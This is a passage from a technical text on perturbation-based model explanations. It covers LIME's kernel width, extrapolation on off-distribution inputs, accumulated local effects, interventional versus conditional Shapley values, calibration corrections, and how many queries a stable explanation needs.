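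The number of bins can still bring a coefficient close to zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the instance's value is 1. With four bins, the instance's bin averages 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the multiplier, which is the difference between them, is about 3.3. With five bins, the instance's bin and the other four both average 0, so the multiplier is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg found this effect in theory and in a ten-feature version of this example, where all ten coefficients fell close to zero when they used five bins instead of four.

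In this version, LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two instances that share a bin in every column. Two nearby points on either side of a bin boundary can get very different explanations. For the cubic, with samples of standard deviation 1 and quartile bins, LIME's coefficient is about −0.34 at x = 0.1 and +0.34 at x = −0.1, although the curve's slope is −0.97 at both points. Changing the kernel width makes no difference, because all the samples outside the bin have equal weight.

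### Why a coefficient can change sign

The width drops out of the default formula for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, whether or not the model is linear. So, apart from the effect of the software's small penalty on large weights, the width changes explanations of tabular data only through interactions between features.

Suppose a loan model has two columns, income and debt. Having an income in the applicant's bin raises the score by 0.2 when the debt is also in the applicant's bin, and lowers it by 0.2 when the debt is in any of the other three. LIME's coefficient for income is a weighted average of +0.2 and −0.2, and a larger width gives the other debt bins more weight. If all bins are equally likely, the coefficient is +0.08 at a width of 0.5, −0.06 at the software's default for two columns (1.06) and −0.10 at a very large width. The positive figure is relevant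 to an applicant whose debt won't change, while a negative one is relevant to someone asking how the model treats that income band in general.

This happens with trained models too. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on data about wines, and one of the first four coefficients changed sign. At very small widths all four shrank towards zero, because so few samples kept any weight that the software's penalty dominated the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a similar reversal for the word "came" in a document. Its coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width.

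### Very large widths, and what images and words add

When the width is very large, every sample has a weight of about 1 and the formulas become simple. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that the coefficient of patch j approaches

2 × (average output with patch j present − average output over all samples)

The factor is 2 because the sampler keeps each patch with probability one half. Rearranging the earlier formula for RISE scores gives the same result. For a table with four bins, the factor is 4/3, and "present" means inside the instance's bin.

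LIME's coefficients average over inputs that may have lost half their content, which can make an essential patch look unimportant. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a handwritten digit, using a detector that returned 1 if every pixel in a chosen shape was bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape crossed p patches, LIME gave each of them about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.125 for four patches. But hiding any one of the four changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would score each at 1, and KernelSHAP, which divides the total change among the patches, would give each 0.25. All three scores are correct averages over different sets of inputs.

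A narrow kernel doesn't solve this for images because the sampler draws almost no nearby inputs. With 100 patches, about 96% of samples hide between 40 and 60 of them. At the default width of 0.25, their weights range only from 0.67 to 0.34. A smaller width would give relatively more weight to the samples with 40 hidden patches, but these are hardly close to the original photograph.

LIME also measures distance by the number of hidden patches, not by how much the picture changes. If the software hides ten patches of plain blue sky by filling each with its own average colour, the photograph looks almost the same, but LIME still counts it as ten steps away. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a patch may score close to zero for this reason even if the model depends on it.

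For text, LIME does draw some inputs near the original. When the kernel width is large, a word's coefficient depends on how much the model's average output with that word present exceeds its average output with other words present. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule that returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words clearly positive coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero.

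They also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word was about 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF score. The theory assumes a very large width, but it matched the results at the default width well, so the default is already close to the large-width limit for this kind of model.

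The analyses of tables, images and text also show that, apart from sampling noise and the small penalty, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest's explanation, for example, is the average of its trees' explanations, provided LIME uses the same settings throughout and doesn't select features first.

### What the default width really is

Published accounts disagree about LIME's default kernel width for tabular data. With d columns, *Explaining the Explainer* gives 0.75·d and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75·d). The code in the public repository, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use lime*, sets the width to 0.75·√d. The documentation in a copy of the source file, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, gives the same formula. For ten columns, the code's default is 2.37, while √(0.75·d) is 2.74 and 0.75·d is 7.5. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*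 gives √d for the R version, but that version's code also multiplies by 0.75.

The square root in the kernel also affects the weights, but the formula in the survey by Knab and colleagues omits it. With the square root, a sample that differs from the instance in every column has a weight of exp(−d/(2 × 0.5625·d)), or 0.41, for any number of columns d. Without it, the weight would be 0.17.

The default width is barely local, since even the most distant samples possible have a weight of 0.41. An average sample, with three-quarters of its columns in other bins, has a weight of 0.51. In a wide table, nearly all samples are about this distant, so their weights are nearly equal. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory because it avoids the very small widths at which coefficients collapse. That is a good reason to choose it for a dependable calculation, but the result is a comparison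 with typical rows of the whole dataset. A user who takes "local" to mean a small change in the application will misread it.

A width also can't be interpreted without knowing the distance formula. LIME's text software has a default width of 25, but it multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so this is the same as 0.25 in the formulas. DEEL-AI's documentation for another implementation gives a default of 45 with a Euclidean distance. Anyone who reports a width should also report the distance formula, the sampler and the number of bins.

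### Can a program choose the width?

One proposal is to pick the width at which the surrogate fits best. For the cubic, this always favours the narrowest neighbourhood, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. R² is 0.999 at s = 0.1 and approaches 1 as s shrinks. The slope of −0.97 at s = 0.1 is very accurate, but only for changes in x of about 0.1. With words or bins, the result may be worse, because if the neighbourhood contains only unaltered copies of the input, a constant fits them perfectly and explains nothing. Poor fit is still a useful warning, since the R² of 0 at s = 0.577 shows that the flat line should be ignored.

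Choosing the kernel width by stability instead tends to favor wide kernels, because they let more samples count and repeated runs then agree better. Knab and colleagues describe OptiLIME, a variant that looks for a width that balances stability against fit. The user no longer has to set the width by hand, but the balance depends on the number of queries. A user who can run ten times as many queries could get stable results from a narrower kernel. They might then receive a different explanation of the same prediction, possibly with a coefficient of the opposite sign, only because they ran more queries.

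Other variants adapt the neighbourhood to the model. According to Knab and colleagues, LSLIME finds the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes, and samples there, while US-LIME concentrates on samples near the boundary. This is sensible if the user wants to know what would change the decision. In the cubic example, suppose a loan requires an output of at least 0.3. Starting from x = 0, the nearest boundary is at x = −0.34, so the applicant should lower x. If the loan requires an output of 1 instead, the only boundary is at x = 1.32, so the applicant should raise x. The cut-off therefore determines how far from the starting point to sample, which can't be determined from the model alone. However, the boundary may be irrelevant to a user who wants to know why a score is 0.9 and not 0.8.

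Reporting several widths is the most informative of these options, and for LIME it takes little extra computation. LIME uses the width only after querying the model, so a program can reweight the same outputs and refit the surrogate. A coefficient that stays positive from a width of 0.5 to a width of 5 supports a much stronger claim than one that is positive only at the default. If the sign changes, the feature's effect depends on how much else changes. Results at narrow widths are reliable only if the sampler drew enough nearby inputs, which the image software usually doesn't.

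Methods that build the width into the altered inputs have to query the model again for each width. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, explained programs that estimate the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, the pattern of light measured at different wavelengths. They raised or lowered the values at neighbouring wavelengths together in a smooth bump. A wide bump blurs the explanation, while a narrow one creates physically unrealistic spectra.

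They chose a bump 0.1 micrometres wide at half its height. Early tests had suggested this width, and a fit to the correlations between wavelengths in simulated spectra gave 0.101. They warn that a molecule can produce both narrow and broad features in a spectrum, so no single width suits them all. Trying several widths was too slow to recommend as routine, because one run of the physics-based program took about 36 minutes for one planet and 6.5 hours for another.

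### The width depends on the question

Clarke and colleagues also had to decide how far to move each measurement, and chose up to two or three times the instrument's noise, depending on the planet, because the true value could reasonably lie in that range. This choice follows from the question of how much a measurement error could change the estimate, so it needs no search for the best fit.

Other questions need different distances. A borrower who can raise her income by 5% needs to know what the model does within that 5%, with her age and postcode fixed. ICE shows this directly, if she reads only that part of the curve. An auditor comparing how the model treats low and high earners needs samples from the whole population, and a wide LIME kernel is closer to that. A lender who wants to reuse an explanation for other applicants needs to know where it stops applying, which an anchor's conditions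 are meant to show.

The derivative needs no width because it is the limit of an ever smaller neighbourhood, and it gives the right answer for a very small change to the input of a smooth model. But many models aren't smooth. If a decision tree changes its output only at an income of £30,000, its derivative is zero for an applicant who earns £29,900, although a rise of £100 would change the result. Text has no infinitely small change, because the smallest change LIME can make to a review is to delete a word. Without a stated purpose, no width is correct for every model, and a user who hasn't chosen one is relying on the purpose implied by someone else's default.

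## What if the altered inputs are unlike real data?

ICE, LIME and Anchors can all query a model on inputs that would never occur. Suppose a loan application lists both annual income and monthly take-home pay. To plot an ICE curve for income, the program raises annual income from £30,000 to £200,000 but leaves take-home pay at £2,000, a combination no real applicant has. LIME's software samples each column separately, so it can produce the same mismatch. Researchers call inputs unlike a model's training data off-distribution. The model still returns an answer, and the explanation program uses it like any other.

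### Why the answers may be arbitrary

Training reduces a model's errors on the training data but doesn't constrain its outputs elsewhere, so two models can agree on every realistic input and differ widely on the rest. Correlated features make this a practical problem. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with two features that lie close to the line x2 = x1, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. When x1 is 0.3, x2 is nearly always between about 0.16 and 0.44. But computing the partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 means setting x1 to 0.3 in every row, including rows where x2 is 0.9.

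Apley generated outcomes from the formula x1 + x2² for 200 such rows and fitted a decision tree. The tree's predictions were far too high where x1 was small and x2 was large, a region with no data, so the partial dependence curve for x1 was too high at its left end. He then trained neural networks on 50 new datasets with slightly noisy outcomes. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to reveal the true effects. A model that is accurate on realistic inputs can therefore still give unreasonable predictions on the altered inputs used to explain it.

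A large number of features can cause the same problem as strong correlation. Goldstein and colleagues point out that data become sparser as the number of features grows, so the model has to extrapolate for many possible inputs.

### A random forest in an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation to show what extrapolation looks like on an ICE plot. The outcomes follow

Y = 10·X1² + [X2 ≥ 0] + noise

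where the square bracket again equals 1 if the condition holds. Both features lie between −1 and 1, but they are never both positive. Each row falls with equal probability into one of the other three quadrants. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows, trained a random forest and drew the ICE curves for X1.

In rows where X2 is positive, X1 is always negative, so the forest has no data on such rows with positive X1. The curves for these rows still rise as X1 goes from 0 to 1, roughly in proportion to X1². The forest probably learned this shape from the rows with negative X2 and applied it to the others, since a tree that splits only on X1 makes the same prediction for both groups at any given X1.

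The curves happen to match the formula, but the data can't support them. Suppose a second formula equals the first everywhere except in the empty quadrant, where it omits the term 10·X1². Apart from the noise, both formulas give the same outcome for every row that could appear in the training data. At X1 = 0.8 and X2 = 0.5, the first gives 7.4 and the second gives 1. A forest trained on data from either formula would produce the same rising curves. These curves correctly show what the forest returns, but they don't provide evidence about real outcomes in that quadrant.

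Goldstein and colleagues show where the curves extrapolate by putting a dot on each curve at the row's observed value of X1. They also colour the curves by the sign of X2. In the group with positive X2, all the dots are on the left half of the plot, so the curves' rise on the right half is extrapolation.

The same check changed their reading of real data on Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, a neural network's predicted score fell as pH increased, then began to rise. The rising part of these curves contained no dots, so they attribute it to extrapolation, probably from the upward trend among high-alcohol wines.

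Each curve has only one dot, so a gap is visible only across a group of similar rows. An analyst has to choose that group, and colouring by one feature may miss a gap that depends on two others. Inputs in an empty stretch may also be realistic. In the depression trial, each patient received one treatment, so the prediction for the other is always for an unobserved case. But the patient could have received that treatment, and a clinician wants to compare the two.

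### Grey patches and pasted pictures

Nearly every altered image is off-distribution, because ordinary photographs don't have grey patches. A classifier still assigns each one to a class. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) note that even a plain block of colour gets a label, although with low confidence.

They tested how much the filler matters by searching for a small set of pixels that still produces the original label when a fixed value replaces all the others. In a photograph of an ibex, the selected pixels changed with the filler. For each of the four fillers shown, the network EfficientNet-V2 still returned "ibex", although none of the selected pixels belonged to the animal. Chanchal and colleagues found no filler that was best for every model and dataset. An explanation of an image should therefore state which filler it used, and a region that stays important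 under several fillers deserves more trust than a region that is important under only one.

Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the images Anchors makes by pasting in another picture are "quite unrealistic". In their example, Google's Inception network was over 90% confident of "beagle" for images in which parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. They conclude that the network can classify an image as a beagle without some features people would consider essential, such as legs. Only strange inputs could have revealed this, but the rule's precision on them is not the chance that the network recognises a beagle in an ordinary photograph.

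### How far do the probabilities go wrong?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner measured how well models stay calibrated when explanation methods alter their inputs, in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (November 2025). Their error measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and is zero for perfect calibration. A two-class model that always reported 88% confidence but was right half the time would have an error of about 0.43.

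Decker and colleagues tested four image classifiers on images with patches set to zero or blurred. The table gives each model's largest error across different amounts of alteration, before and after a correction they call ReCalX.

| Classifier | Zeros, before | Zeros, after | Blur, before | Blur, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
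| ViT | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Blurring patches caused much smaller errors than replacing them with zeros for three of the four models. But a blurred patch may still contain enough information for the model to recognise the object, so smaller errors don't make blurring the better baseline. For tabular data, Decker and colleagues replaced values with the column's mean, and the largest errors ranged from 0.012 to 0.863 across two kinds of neural network and four datasets.

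ReCalX divides the network's logits, or raw class scores, by a number called the temperature. If two classes have logits that differ by 4, the higher one gets a probability of 98%. At a temperature of 2, it gets 88%. Ordinary temperature scaling chooses one temperature using unaltered inputs, and this made the largest error for ViT worse, raising it from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX chooses several:

1. Take some labelled examples (200 per dataset in the experiments) and make altered copies with different shares of their features changed.
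2. Group the copies by that share, for example into ten bins.
3. For each bin, find the temperature that makes the probabilities fit the true labels best.
4. When explaining a prediction, apply the temperature for the relevant bin to each altered input.

The correction never changes which class has the highest probability, but it changes the differences between probabilities and therefore the feature scores. It can be applied through an API that returns the probabilities of all classes, because their logarithms can be used in place of the logits. The user also needs labelled examples, and the feature scores then explain the corrected probabilities rather than the ones the API returned.

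Decker and colleagues then measured how much explanations changed after tiny changes to the image. With ReCalX, the average change in the explanations fell by 9% to 23% for LIME and by 3% to 23% for KernelSHAP, depending on the model and filler. The explanations became steadier, though they could still be wrong.

A second test removed the features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the model without them. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 33% when they were ranked with ReCalX and by 24% when they were ranked without it. The ReCalX ranking was better at finding features that carry unique information. However, a retrained model may use different features from the original, so this test doesn't establish that the ranking describes the original model better.

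They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort a single explanation. At 95% confidence, the limit on the mean squared difference is about 4.9 even with perfect calibration. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can't exceed 4 anyway. The evidence for ReCalX therefore comes from the experiments.

Poor calibration is an accidental fault, but researchers have also deliberately built models whose perturbation explanations misdescribe them.

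### Switching off the model instead of the input

In October 2025, Chanchal and colleagues proposed avoiding fillers. Their program, ConvAD, leaves the image unaltered and carries a mask through the network alongside it. At chosen points between layers, it sets to zero the activations that come from the masked part of the image, so they can't affect later layers. When nothing is masked, the modified network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

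Researchers tested ConvAD on three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets. To check an explanation, they pasted its pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network kept the original label. ConvAD's average result was 30% to 40% better than those of the alternatives. The network kept the label much less often on ordinary photographs, only about 20% of the time even for explanations chosen to preserve at least 90% of the original confidence.

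ConvAD requires the user to modify the network's internal calculations, so black-box access is not enough. The current version also works only for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. A filter at the edge of the mask covers both visible and hidden pixels, so some hidden information leaks through. A zero activation is arguably still a baseline, though one inside the network, and later layers may rarely have received so many zeros in training.

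### Accumulated local effects

One remedy for tables needs only queries and some realistic rows. Apley calls it accumulated local effects (ALE), and it replaces the large changes behind a partial dependence plot with small ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. Query each row twice with its other features fixed, once with the feature at the lower edge of the row's interval and once at the upper edge.
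3. Average the differences in output within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

If z_k is the upper edge of interval k, n_k is the number of rows in it and c_i is the rest of row i, the curve before the final shift is

ALE(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) · Σ_i [f(z_k, c_i) − f(z_(k−1), c_i)]

where k runs up to the interval that contains v, and i runs over the rows in interval k. A low earner's income changes only within a low band and a high earner's only within a high one, so the altered rows stay close to real ones.

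A simpler repair, which Friedman rejected, would average the model's outputs only for real rows near each value of the feature. In the x1 + x2² example, this average rises by 1.05, from about 0.39 at x1 = 0.3 to 1.44 at x1 = 0.8. Only 0.5 of that rise is the true effect of x1. The rest comes from x2, which rises along with x1. ALE avoids this mistake because both queries for a row use the same x2, so x2² cancels when the program subtracts one output from the other. In Apley's tests, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects for both the tree and the neural networks.

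ALE also takes few queries. With n rows it takes 2n, regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence plot with 50 grid values takes 50n. For 200 rows, that is 400 queries compared with 10,000.

But ALE produces one average curve, so it can't explain an individual prediction as ICE can. Opposite effects within an interval can still cancel out. The curve also joins small changes measured on different people, so it doesn't show what would happen to a low earner whose income rose across the whole range. The number of intervals matters too, since wide ones bring back some of the extrapolation and narrow ones contain few rows.

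Interactions also make the plots harder to interpret. Suppose the model is x1·x2 and the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x1 is flat, while its ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x1² − 1)/2. Apley doesn't claim that either is right, and recommends examining the joint effect of the two features, for which he also provides an ALE version.

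### Sampling from a model of the data

Another remedy for single predictions is to keep LIME's surrogate but draw more realistic samples. Knab and colleagues describe several such variants. GMM-LIME fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the data and samples from it, so correlated columns stay correlated in the samples. MeLIME can use any of several generators, including a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples and generate similar ones. DLIME takes real neighbours of the instance from a clustered dataset. For text, SS-LIME replaces words with others of similar meaning.

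Anchors partly avoids unrealistic inputs in tables, because the columns it copies from a real row are consistent with each other. But those columns may still conflict with the ones the rule fixes. For example, if a rule fixes income at £200,000, the altered row can contain the take-home pay of someone who earns £30,000.

To avoid conflicting feature values, a method has to draw the missing values from cases that match the values still present, which is hard to do well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) write in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that using only exact matches in a dataset often gives plausible inputs a probability of zero, even when the dataset is large. Other methods estimate the missing values by assuming that the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution or by training an autoencoder, but errors in these estimates cause errors in the explanation.

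For images, a generative model can replace a removed region with what was probably there. If a program removes one wheel from a photograph of a car, the generative model will probably add another wheel. The altered photograph looks natural, but the classifier's output hardly changes, so the wheel scores close to zero even if the classifier relies heavily on wheels. Covering the wheel with a grey patch might have revealed that reliance. More realistic inputs therefore make the classifier's outputs more dependable, but they also change what the explanation measures.

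### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. They discuss it for Shapley values, which need an expected output for each set of known features. An interventional calculation draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional calculation, which they call observational, draws them from cases that match the known ones.

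Suppose a model scores loan applicants by income alone, so f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 is income and x2 is savings. The two features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One applicant has a value of 1 for both.

| What is known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
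| Savings | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ when only savings are known. In that case the conditional calculation gives an expected output of 0.8, because an applicant with high savings probably has a high income too. Each Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The interventional values are 1 for income and 0 for savings. The conditional values are (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for income and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 for savings, although the model never uses savings.

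An applicant who acted on the conditional explanation might save more money and find that the model still gave her the same score. But the explanation's value of 0.4 for savings correctly reflects that savings help predict the model's output. Such values can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other columns as a substitute for a protected characteristic that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a model of five-year mortality that didn't use body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features the model did use.

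Conditional values can also be identical for models that work differently. If income and savings were perfectly correlated, each would get half the credit whether the model used income, savings or their average. The three models would give the same output for every real applicant, and only inputs unlike real data would reveal the difference.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they test each option where they expect it to do well. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features under each option and replaced the top ones with their average values. Predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model that ranking measures how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average.

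Their other test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model ignored. The conditional choice makes sense here because a biologist deciding which genes to test next wants to understand the disease, not this particular model. Another option is to replace Lasso with Elastic Net, a related method that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

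Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every use, because conditional values treat association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, where impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features. Sarpong and Commey also describe a compromise, which is to compute interventional values only from realistic feature combinations. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing.

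Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to both choices for ranking features over a whole dataset. Independent sampling relies on extrapolation, while conditional sampling underrates correlated features. In the loan example, income keeps only 36% of its usual variance once savings are known, so varying income only within those limits makes it look far less important than it is. They propose adding up small changes along paths through the real data, as ALE does. In their tests, this gave rankings similar to those from independent sampling when the model extrapolated well, and more reliable ones when it didn't. Apley also invented ALE, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

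The interventional answer is usually the relevant one for a customer who wants to know what would change a decision, provided the queried changes could really happen. Someone studying the disease or the market behind the data has a better reason to choose the conditional answer. The conditional answer requires a good sample of the data as well as access to the model, and an API normally provides only access to the model.

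## How many queries does a stable explanation need?

LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and Anchors all draw their altered inputs at random. Two runs on the same model and loan application query the model on different inputs, so they can return different explanations. Occlusion and ICE don't have this run-to-run variation because they make the same queries every time.

An explanation can also change between two nearly identical inputs, such as applications with incomes of £29,900 and £30,100. This is called input sensitivity, and it may be correct, because a faithful explanation should change at £30,000 if the model treats applicants differently above that income. Knab and colleagues group both kinds of change under "stability" and point out that someone who sees an explanation change can't tell which part of the process caused it.

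### Sampling or the model?

Run-to-run variation comes from sampling, so it shrinks as the number of queries grows. Any input sensitivity that remains after a very large number of queries must come from the model or from a fixed part of the method, such as LIME's bin boundaries.

According to Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME can be stable for linear models but isn't always stable for non-linear ones. They measured input sensitivity by comparing the instance with nearby inputs and taking the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. Sampling noise can inflate this ratio. If noise alone moves an explanation by 0.02, two inputs 0.01 apart get a ratio of 2, and two inputs 0.001 apart get 20, even if the model treats them identically.

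Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that choose more informative masks, and used this measure to compare them with the originals. With the same number of queries, the new versions were 53% more stable on average. The gain probably came from better sampling, since the new versions would give the same coefficients as the originals if they used the same masks. Some of the apparent input sensitivity must therefore have been run-to-run variation.

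The stability of an explanation also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME's explanations for four kinds of tree-based classifier. Random forests scored highest on all three datasets. On data about staff leaving a company, the random forest scored 0.745 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, scored 0.524.

### Why halving the error takes four times the queries

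The "not bad" example has only four masks, so nobody needs to sample them, but it shows how sampling error behaves. Suppose a program draws N masks at random, keeps each word with probability one half and gives every mask equal weight. A coefficient's standard error, its typical distance from the value it would reach with unlimited queries, is then about

standard error ≈ 2s / √N

where s is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's prediction. For "not bad", that gap is 0.225 for every mask. The coefficients settle at 0.35 for "not" and 0.15 for "bad", a difference of 0.20. The table shows how often a run would put the two words in the wrong order, and how often it would do so if the difference were only 0.02.

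| Queries | Standard error | Wrong order, difference of 0.20 | Wrong order, difference of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09 | 6% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.023 | almost never | 26% |
| 2,500 | 0.009 | almost never | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | almost never | 0.1% |

Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. This is why repeated runs often give the same top feature but different fourth and fifth features, which tend to have similar coefficients.

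The coefficients vary between runs because the surrogate fits the model imperfectly and each run samples different errors. The model itself always returns the same output for the same mask. If that output were exactly linear in the masks, s would be zero, and every run with enough different masks would give the same coefficients.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a number of samples proportional to

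d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε²

is enough to bring LIME's coefficients for an image within ε of their limit, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. The ε² is the square-root law again, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves the same dependence for a continuous version of LIME. The other factors are too pessimistic to plan with. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many patches or the width is small.

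### When a few samples carry most of the weight

A narrow kernel wastes queries, because LIME queries the model on every sample but gives the distant ones almost no weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a sample's weight. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight.

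Suppose the weight halves for each word removed, as in one of the earlier fits to "not bad". With 20 words, 1,000 random masks are worth about 122 equally weighted ones, and with 50 words, about five. The number drops this fast because a typical mask removes half the words, so its weight falls exponentially with the length of the text.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give an example in which two seeds (the numbers that start a random generator) produced very different explanations of one image, and they blame small weights. The Jaccard index, the number of features in both explanations divided by the number in at least one, was below 0.4, even though each run used 16,384 samples. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, their version of the kernel gives an image missing one patch a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about two samples in 100,000 miss one patch or none. As with the wine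 model earlier, the penalty on large coefficients then pushes the explanation towards zero. These small weights depend on measuring distance by the number of missing patches. With the cosine distance discussed earlier, an image missing half its patches still has a weight of 0.50.

Their repair builds the weights into the sampler. When each removal halves the weight, the program can keep each word with probability 2/3 and weight all samples equally. The explanation approaches the same limit, and all 1,000 queries count in full. This removes variation instead of hiding it, but it doesn't help when the kernel is extremely narrow. At a width of 0.25 in their formula, the new sampler would alter only about one in 440,000 copies of a 20-patch image. Removing the patches one at a time would take far fewer queries.

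### What the 2019 studies found

Zhang and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs and counted how often it selected each feature. They also examined how the results varied across sampling settings and inputs.

Their main test used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions using three of the features, and in each region a different linear rule decided the label. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model, then ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region. The selected features varied between runs, and LIME tended to pick the three that defined the regions, even where other features decided the label. When they drew samples ten times closer to one of the points, LIME found the right local features for the random forest. More queries at the original distance would only have made LIME return the less relevant features more consistently.

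Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy because they agreed between runs and between two defendants. The agreement shows that sampling noise was small, but the artificial data had shown that LIME can repeatedly select a feature that isn't the one that matters locally.

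In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) explained predictions for one patient in each of three medical datasets ten times, using 5,000 samples per run. The average Jaccard distance between runs (one minus the Jaccard index) was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists run-to-run variation among LIME's limitations.

### Fixed neighbourhoods

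Zafar and Khan's own method, DLIME, avoids random sampling altogether:

1. Divide the training data into clusters of similar rows.
2. Find the training row nearest to the instance and take the cluster it belongs to.
3. Query the model on the rows in that cluster and fit a linear model to the outputs.

The Jaccard distance between runs was zero in every test because nothing in the procedure is random. Running ordinary LIME with the same seed every time would also give zero. Both methods make an explanation reproducible, which is useful if somebody wants to check it, but they hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

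In DLIME, the uncertainty comes from the choice of dataset instead of random sampling. The hepatitis data had only 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training. These were split into two clusters, so the smaller had at most 32 rows for a regression on about 20 features. A different group of patients might have produced a quite different explanation. Zafar and Khan accept that a dataset's size may affect the accuracy of the explanations, and *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the linear model may fit badly where there are few training points. With only two clusters, the neighbourhood is also hardly local.

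Published comparisons can put too much weight on this kind of stability. In one test in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the average Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME, which uses a stopping rule, and 1.00 for ITL-LIME, which replaces random samples with real cases. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation is right, which requires separate evidence.

### Stopping rules

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, keep the random samples but let a statistical test decide how many to draw. At each step, LIME's Lasso adds the feature most correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. S-LIME checks each choice:

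1. Compare the two leading candidates and estimate whether their order would hold in a fresh sample.
2. If the evidence is strong enough, add the leader and go on to the next feature.
3. If it isn't, calculate a larger sample size, draw that many samples and start again.
4. Stop testing once the sample size reaches a preset maximum, and accept whatever order results.

The new sample size is

n′ = n · (z required / z observed)²

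where z is the difference between the candidates in units of its sampling error. Suppose the test requires 1.645 and finds 0.5 after 1,000 samples. It then asks for about 10,800. The maximum deals with ties, as the tolerance ε does in Anchors.

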